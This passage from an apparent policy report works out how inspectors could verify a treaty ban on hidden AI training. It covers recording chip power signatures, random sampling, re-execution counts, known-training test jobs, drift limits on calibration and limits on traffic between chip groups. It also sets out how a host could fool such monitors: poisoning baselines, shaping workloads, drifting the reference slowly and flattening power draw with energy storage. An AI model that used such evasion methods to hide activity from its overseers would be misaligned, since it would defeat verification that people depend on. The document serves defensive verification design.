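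| Calibrate afresh after a change of chip or software | An upgrade that resets the baseline | Scher and Thiergart propose a new code review; the rest is an inference | The host decides when to upgrade |

### Before any recording

The host gives the inspector a list of every workload it intends to run, and the list can't change until calibration ends. If a late addition enters the threshold recordings but not the baseline, the monitor can miss both that workload and others the baseline lacks. In Kimpson's test, the baseline lacked both idle time and prefill. The monitor flagged every window of prefill until idle recordings were added to the threshold set, after which it flagged none. A workload that the host declares late should therefore enter both the baseline and the threshold recordings, or neither.

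The parties also agree in advance on the false-alarm rate and on how many flagged windows trigger an alarm. Choosing these early may do little harm. With a complete baseline, Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes at every false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, and under every alarm rule from two flagged windows out of three to five out of five.

The measuring equipment needs more care. Kimpson's recorder did not filter out frequencies too high for it to capture, and in idle recordings the resulting interference may have been up to 13 times as strong as the signal. Idle recordings largely set the threshold, so a different recorder could have produced a different one. For a meter on a whole facility, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds that detection needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. It also warns that an energy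 store large enough to flatten the facility's power draw would erase any signature. The agreed configuration should therefore cover batteries and power supplies as well as chips and software.

The host will know all these rules. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* goes further and assumes that the operator also knows the detector's threshold, which is a sensible assumption for a treaty. The inspector has to keep secret which machines, moments and test jobs it will select.

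### Drawing machines and moments

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how inspectors could look for tampering by naming a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, then examining them once the operator provides access. The same draw can decide which chips to record. If each party contributes part of the random number without first seeing the other's part, neither can steer the result.

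The inspector can also draw time windows. Suppose probes record every selected chip continuously for eight weeks. After the host submits its list of jobs and the hashes that fix their records, the inspector draws 10,000 five-second windows from the whole period. This makes shaping harder, and it spreads the reference over many sessions, as Kimpson recommends.

A host can defeat the draw if it is willing to shape its work all year. Human evidence may then help more than sensors, because an engineer would know why a facility had started running odd jobs every night. In the paper mill cases, FERC relied on emails and testimony to argue that the mills had intended fraud. Scher and Thiergart recommend whistleblower programs and a right to interview the people who work on AI projects.

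### How many records to re-execute

Rearranged, the earlier formula for catching false records gives the number of re-executions an inspector needs. For a 95% chance of finding at least one when a share p of the records is false, that takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

checks, rounded up. For p = 1% that gives 299.

Passing 299 checks makes a false share above 1% unlikely, but the host can still seriously weaken a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate by keeping the false share slightly below 1%. The next table uses the single-score example, in which a monitor calibrated on clean data catches 92% of training.

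| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Detection rate if the host planted that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | roughly half |
| 0.5% | 598 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 92% |

An inspector who has to rely on the host's recordings to set the threshold should therefore plan on about 600 checks. A lower false-alarm rate requires more checks. At a rate of 0.1%, the inspector would need about 6,000 to rule out a false share of 0.05%, half the false-alarm rate.

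The inspector must sample random moments of the chip's time rather than jobs, because a long job takes up more moments than a short one and is therefore more likely to be sampled. Suppose a chip ran 1,000 declared jobs in a week, and the host hid 100 minutes of training, about 1% of the week, inside one of them. A random sample of 299 jobs would include that job only 30% of the time, while a random sample of 299 moments would include at least one moment of the hidden training 95% of the time.

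A confirmed false label should void the whole recording. Deleting only that record could leave others that are also false, since finding one among 299 is compatible with a true rate of false records as high as 1.6%. A hardware fault can also cause a mismatch in a single rerun, so the inspector would first repeat the check.

If each check reran ten minutes of chip time, 598 checks would take only about 100 chip-hours, though the host would still have to store what the reruns need.

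### A threshold that the host does not set

Reruns do not protect against shaped jobs, so the inspector also needs some data that the host did not choose. Such data are scarce, and they matter most for setting the threshold, because in Kimpson's contamination tests the run closest to declared work went undetected after far less tampering with the threshold recordings than with the baseline.

The host's witnessed jobs can therefore define the baseline, while jobs that the inspector draws from a pre-approved list set the threshold. A 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 windows, but with only 99 the threshold would depend on the single highest score. A thousand windows would make the threshold steadier and take 83 minutes on one chip. The baseline must also include the inspector's jobs, or they will look unusual and push the threshold up, as idle time did in Kimpson's test.

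Errors in this arrangement tend to be visible. If the host's honest work looks unlike anything the inspector ran, the monitor raises an alarm. In Kimpson's test with idle time missing from the calibration data, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle period. After an alarm, the inspector can rerun the work that triggered it and decide whether to add it to the calibration data. A host that wanted a higher threshold would have to ask for one and say which job required it.

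The inspector should still calculate the threshold that the host's own recordings would have produced. The inspector can use a large gap between the two thresholds to identify which of the host's jobs to examine, though the gap doesn't prove poisoning.

How well the inspector's jobs stand in for the host's is an open question, and nobody has tested this division of labor.

### Comparing a job with an efficient run

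A host can shape a job by choosing what to run or how to run it. An efficient rerun addresses how the host runs it. The inspector runs a sample of a declared job, such as inference with a particular model, using sensible settings on the same type of chip, and compares the results with the host's recording.

Suppose the host's version of the job took 1,000 chip-hours and the efficient version would take 600. The inspector puts the efficient run's signature in the baseline in place of the host's and counts the other 400 chip-hours as unexplained in the compute accounting, without having to decide whether the host was careless or dishonest. An honest host can run the job more efficiently or accept the alarms.

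Measurements by Kimpson and colleagues show how much a host could shift a baseline through its choice of settings. On one type of GPU, the energy per operation for the same kind of calculation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and 1.9 with the data. They estimate, but did not measure, a further factor of about 1.5 from clock speed and voltage. Four chips of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, so a careful comparison on matching chips could reveal fairly small distortions if the inspector knows the format, the data and the clock speed.

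Rerunning the declared work gains almost nothing unless the inspector knows the chips' clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, when the clock speed is known, the rerun reduces the hidden work that a power meter cannot rule out from 1.16 times the machine's capacity to 0.34 times, assuming the inspector's chips differ from the host's by a few percent. With a larger difference, as there might be between manufacturers, the figure would be about 0.54. If the clock speed is unknown, it stays near 1. A chip could report its own clock speed, the facility could lock all clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might detect the frequency, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods usable today.

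The comparison must cover chip-hours as well as signatures. Baker and colleagues worry that a host might run a workload in fewer chip-hours while keeping its physical signature, which would free the remaining chip-hours for something else.

Some waste is also legitimate, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. If the inspector allows that much for every declared run, a host that avoids the repetition gains spare computing equal to half of what the run needs. The inspector should therefore ask the host to declare any repetition, then check the declaration in the rerun.

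These steps don't help with a useful, efficient fine-tuning job that happens to resemble forbidden training. The safest course is to leave such jobs out of the baseline and both sets of recordings, let them set off the alarm, and clear each alarm by checking the job's own record. If 1,000 chips spend 2% of their time fine-tuning, this work takes the equivalent of 20 chips, and rerunning a random 5% of it would take one.

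### Testing the monitor with known training

Kimpson's test with known training can expose a silent failure, whether it comes from false labels, shaped jobs or plain mistakes. If the monitor catches every one of n test jobs, the inspector can claim with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least d, where

dⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A monitor that caught only 90% of such jobs would have a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. The number of jobs needed rises quickly with the claimed detection rate, and rises further if the inspector allows one miss.

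| Claimed detection rate | Jobs needed if the monitor catches all | Jobs needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good monitor can fail these tests. One that catches 95% of the jobs would catch 29 out of 29 only 23% of the time. To pass reliably, it would have to catch about 99.8%. The parties should decide before the first test whether to allow a miss, because otherwise they will have to negotiate after each failure about whether to try again.

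The 29 jobs have to be separate runs on different chips at different times. Kimpson's 188 detections would support a claim of 98.4% if they were independent, but they came from seven recordings of one chip on one day, and all used the same disguise. Twenty-nine windows from a single run would be very weak evidence about the next run.

The choice of jobs matters more than their number. Kimpson's contamination tests showed that the jobs have to resemble declared work as closely as the training a host would try to hide does. If the monitor is a classifier, the jobs must also use disguises it has not learned, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was weakest against those.

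An average over all disguises would also mislead, since the host will choose the one that works best. Testing each of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families of disguise 29 times would take 580 jobs. At ten minutes each, that is about four days on one chip, or about five hours on twenty.

During these tests, a host that has poisoned the baseline wants the alarm to go off every time, as the inspector does, and it could clear other work from the chip to make the test job stand out. The inspector should therefore run test jobs beside ordinary work, on randomly chosen chips and at random times.

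The treaty may forbid the training that the test requires, but Kimpson offers a way around this. One of the recorded runs went through every step of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed, and the monitor still flagged every window. A test job like this leaves a training signature without producing a trained model.

### A limit on total movement

After calibration, both parties keep a sealed copy of the recordings, the threshold and the test results. The monitor may update itself, but the inspector measures each new baseline against this frozen copy as well as against the previous version. With c₀ and r₀ for the frozen center and radius, and cₜ for the center after update t, the total movement is

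mₜ = ‖cₜ − c₀‖ / r₀.

Suppose the treaty limits each update to 5% of the frozen radius, and the host moves the center by 2% each week, always toward training. The single-score example then gives the following results.

| Update | Movement in this step | Total movement | Limit of 5% per step | Limit of 20% in total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | passes | passes | 92% |
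| 10 | 2% | 20% | passes | passes | 83% |
| 11 | 2% | 22% | passes | fails | 82% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | passes | already failed | 18% |

The per-step limit never stops the host because every step is small, and lowering that limit to 1% would only make the host take 100 weeks instead of 50. The total limit stops the host in the eleventh week.

A limit on total movement also separates a steady push from random drift. If each weekly step of 2% went up or down at random, the center would typically end about 14% from where it started after 50 weeks. It would cross the 20% limit at some point in that period about one time in four, so a breach calls for an inquiry but does not prove poisoning.

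If the host widened the spread by 20% as well as shifting the center, detection in the example would fall to 69%, even with the center and spread both within their limits. The parties therefore need separate limits on the center, the spread and the threshold, and should test the monitor with all three at their maximum.

That suggests working backwards from the detection rate. To keep detection at 90% in the example, the threshold could rise by at most about half a point, or 6% of the radius. The 20% limit is a round number, and a real treaty would have to derive its own limit from the test jobs.

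Each update should pass the training tests before it takes effect. Most of this testing needs no new runs, because the inspector can score the stored recordings of earlier test jobs with the new baseline and threshold. A few new runs would show whether the chips still behave as they did. The inspector should also track how far the lowest-scoring test job lies above the threshold, which was only 0.029 in Kimpson's experiment. If that margin shrinks, the inspector can see the problem while the monitor still catches every test job.

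### New chips and new software

A new chip model or a major software change can shift honest signatures by more than any sensible limit allows. The inspector then has to repeat the whole procedure rather than raise the limit.

The inspector can use stored data from other chips to build an interim monitor, but this can't replace new tests. Rahman and Tajdari's good results on unfamiliar chips were for undisguised work, and the new configuration needs its own frozen reference. The old reference still applies to any old chips that remain.

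An upgrade could also let the host choose when calibration happens. To prevent this, the treaty can require notice of upgrades and let the inspector draw the recording period from the weeks that follow. Hours on the new chips count as unverified until calibration ends, so a three-week calibration of 1,000 chips leaves 504,000 chip-hours unverified. At the speed and 50% utilization in the earlier accounting example, that is enough for about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the 10²⁶ at which a US executive order once required developers to report a training run. A treaty with a threshold of that size can tolerate this gap if upgrades are rare, but the inspector should add up the gaps over the year, because a host that upgraded a different thousand chips every week would always have some unverified hardware.

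### What the procedure costs

The largest drawback is probably the recalibration that honest drift requires. If a host's signature drifts by 2% of the radius a week in one direction, a 20% limit requires about five recalibrations a year, and the 6% limit requires 13. Each one takes inspectors, reruns and chip time, and gives a dishonest host another opportunity to influence the reference. Inspectors might prefer a somewhat looser limit with more frequent training tests.

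Tight limits also cause more alarms. The single alarm in Kimpson's 8.8 hours of declared work is weak evidence for a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 alarms a day, too many for the inspector to investigate individually. A large training run needs many chips at once, so the system might call in a human only when a group of chips triggers alarms together, and handle single alarms with automatic reruns. This would weaken the guard against training split into small groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart expect from a state that wants to hide its training.

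Checking the false-alarm rate takes time as well. If a monitor raises no alarm in T hours of permitted work, the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show that a chip raises less than one false alarm a month, the inspector needs 2,160 chip-hours without an alarm, or 90 chips for a day. Chips that run the same job at the same time provide less evidence.

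### If the host refuses inspector-run jobs

An honest host may still refuse to run the inspector's jobs for fear of exposing its secrets, even with published models and isolated chips. It could then offer to run the test jobs itself, with the inspector choosing which job to run and when.

If the host still refuses, the inspector should not conclude that it has cheated. But the refusal leaves the inspector without a measured detection rate, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the host is complying. The inspector should count the hours on those chips as unverified, whatever the monitor shows. An alarm is still useful as a tip, because work that looks unlike anything declared deserves an inquiry.

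The host can also reduce the unverified hours by accepting more re-execution, switching off chips it does not need, or accepting limits on the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider switching off chips feasible now because inspectors can confirm it from the power supply, and limiting connections needs no baseline.

Scher and Thiergart work out an example with groups of 128 chips. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model, would need about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction between groups, because the groups must keep exchanging model updates. Inference needs only the text going in and out, at most about 85 kilobytes a second. Even assuming that better methods could cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, they arrive at a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would slow such training about a hundredfold. Inspectors could check the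 cables and switches with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

Training methods that need less communication would make the limits less effective, services that produce images or video might not work under them, and they do not stop a run small enough to fit within one group. But the host cannot poison them by choosing what to run while the inspectors record. If a host rejects inspector-run jobs, broader re-execution and these limits, the inspector has to report that it cannot verify the host's chips, and the other parties must decide whether the treaty is still worth keeping.
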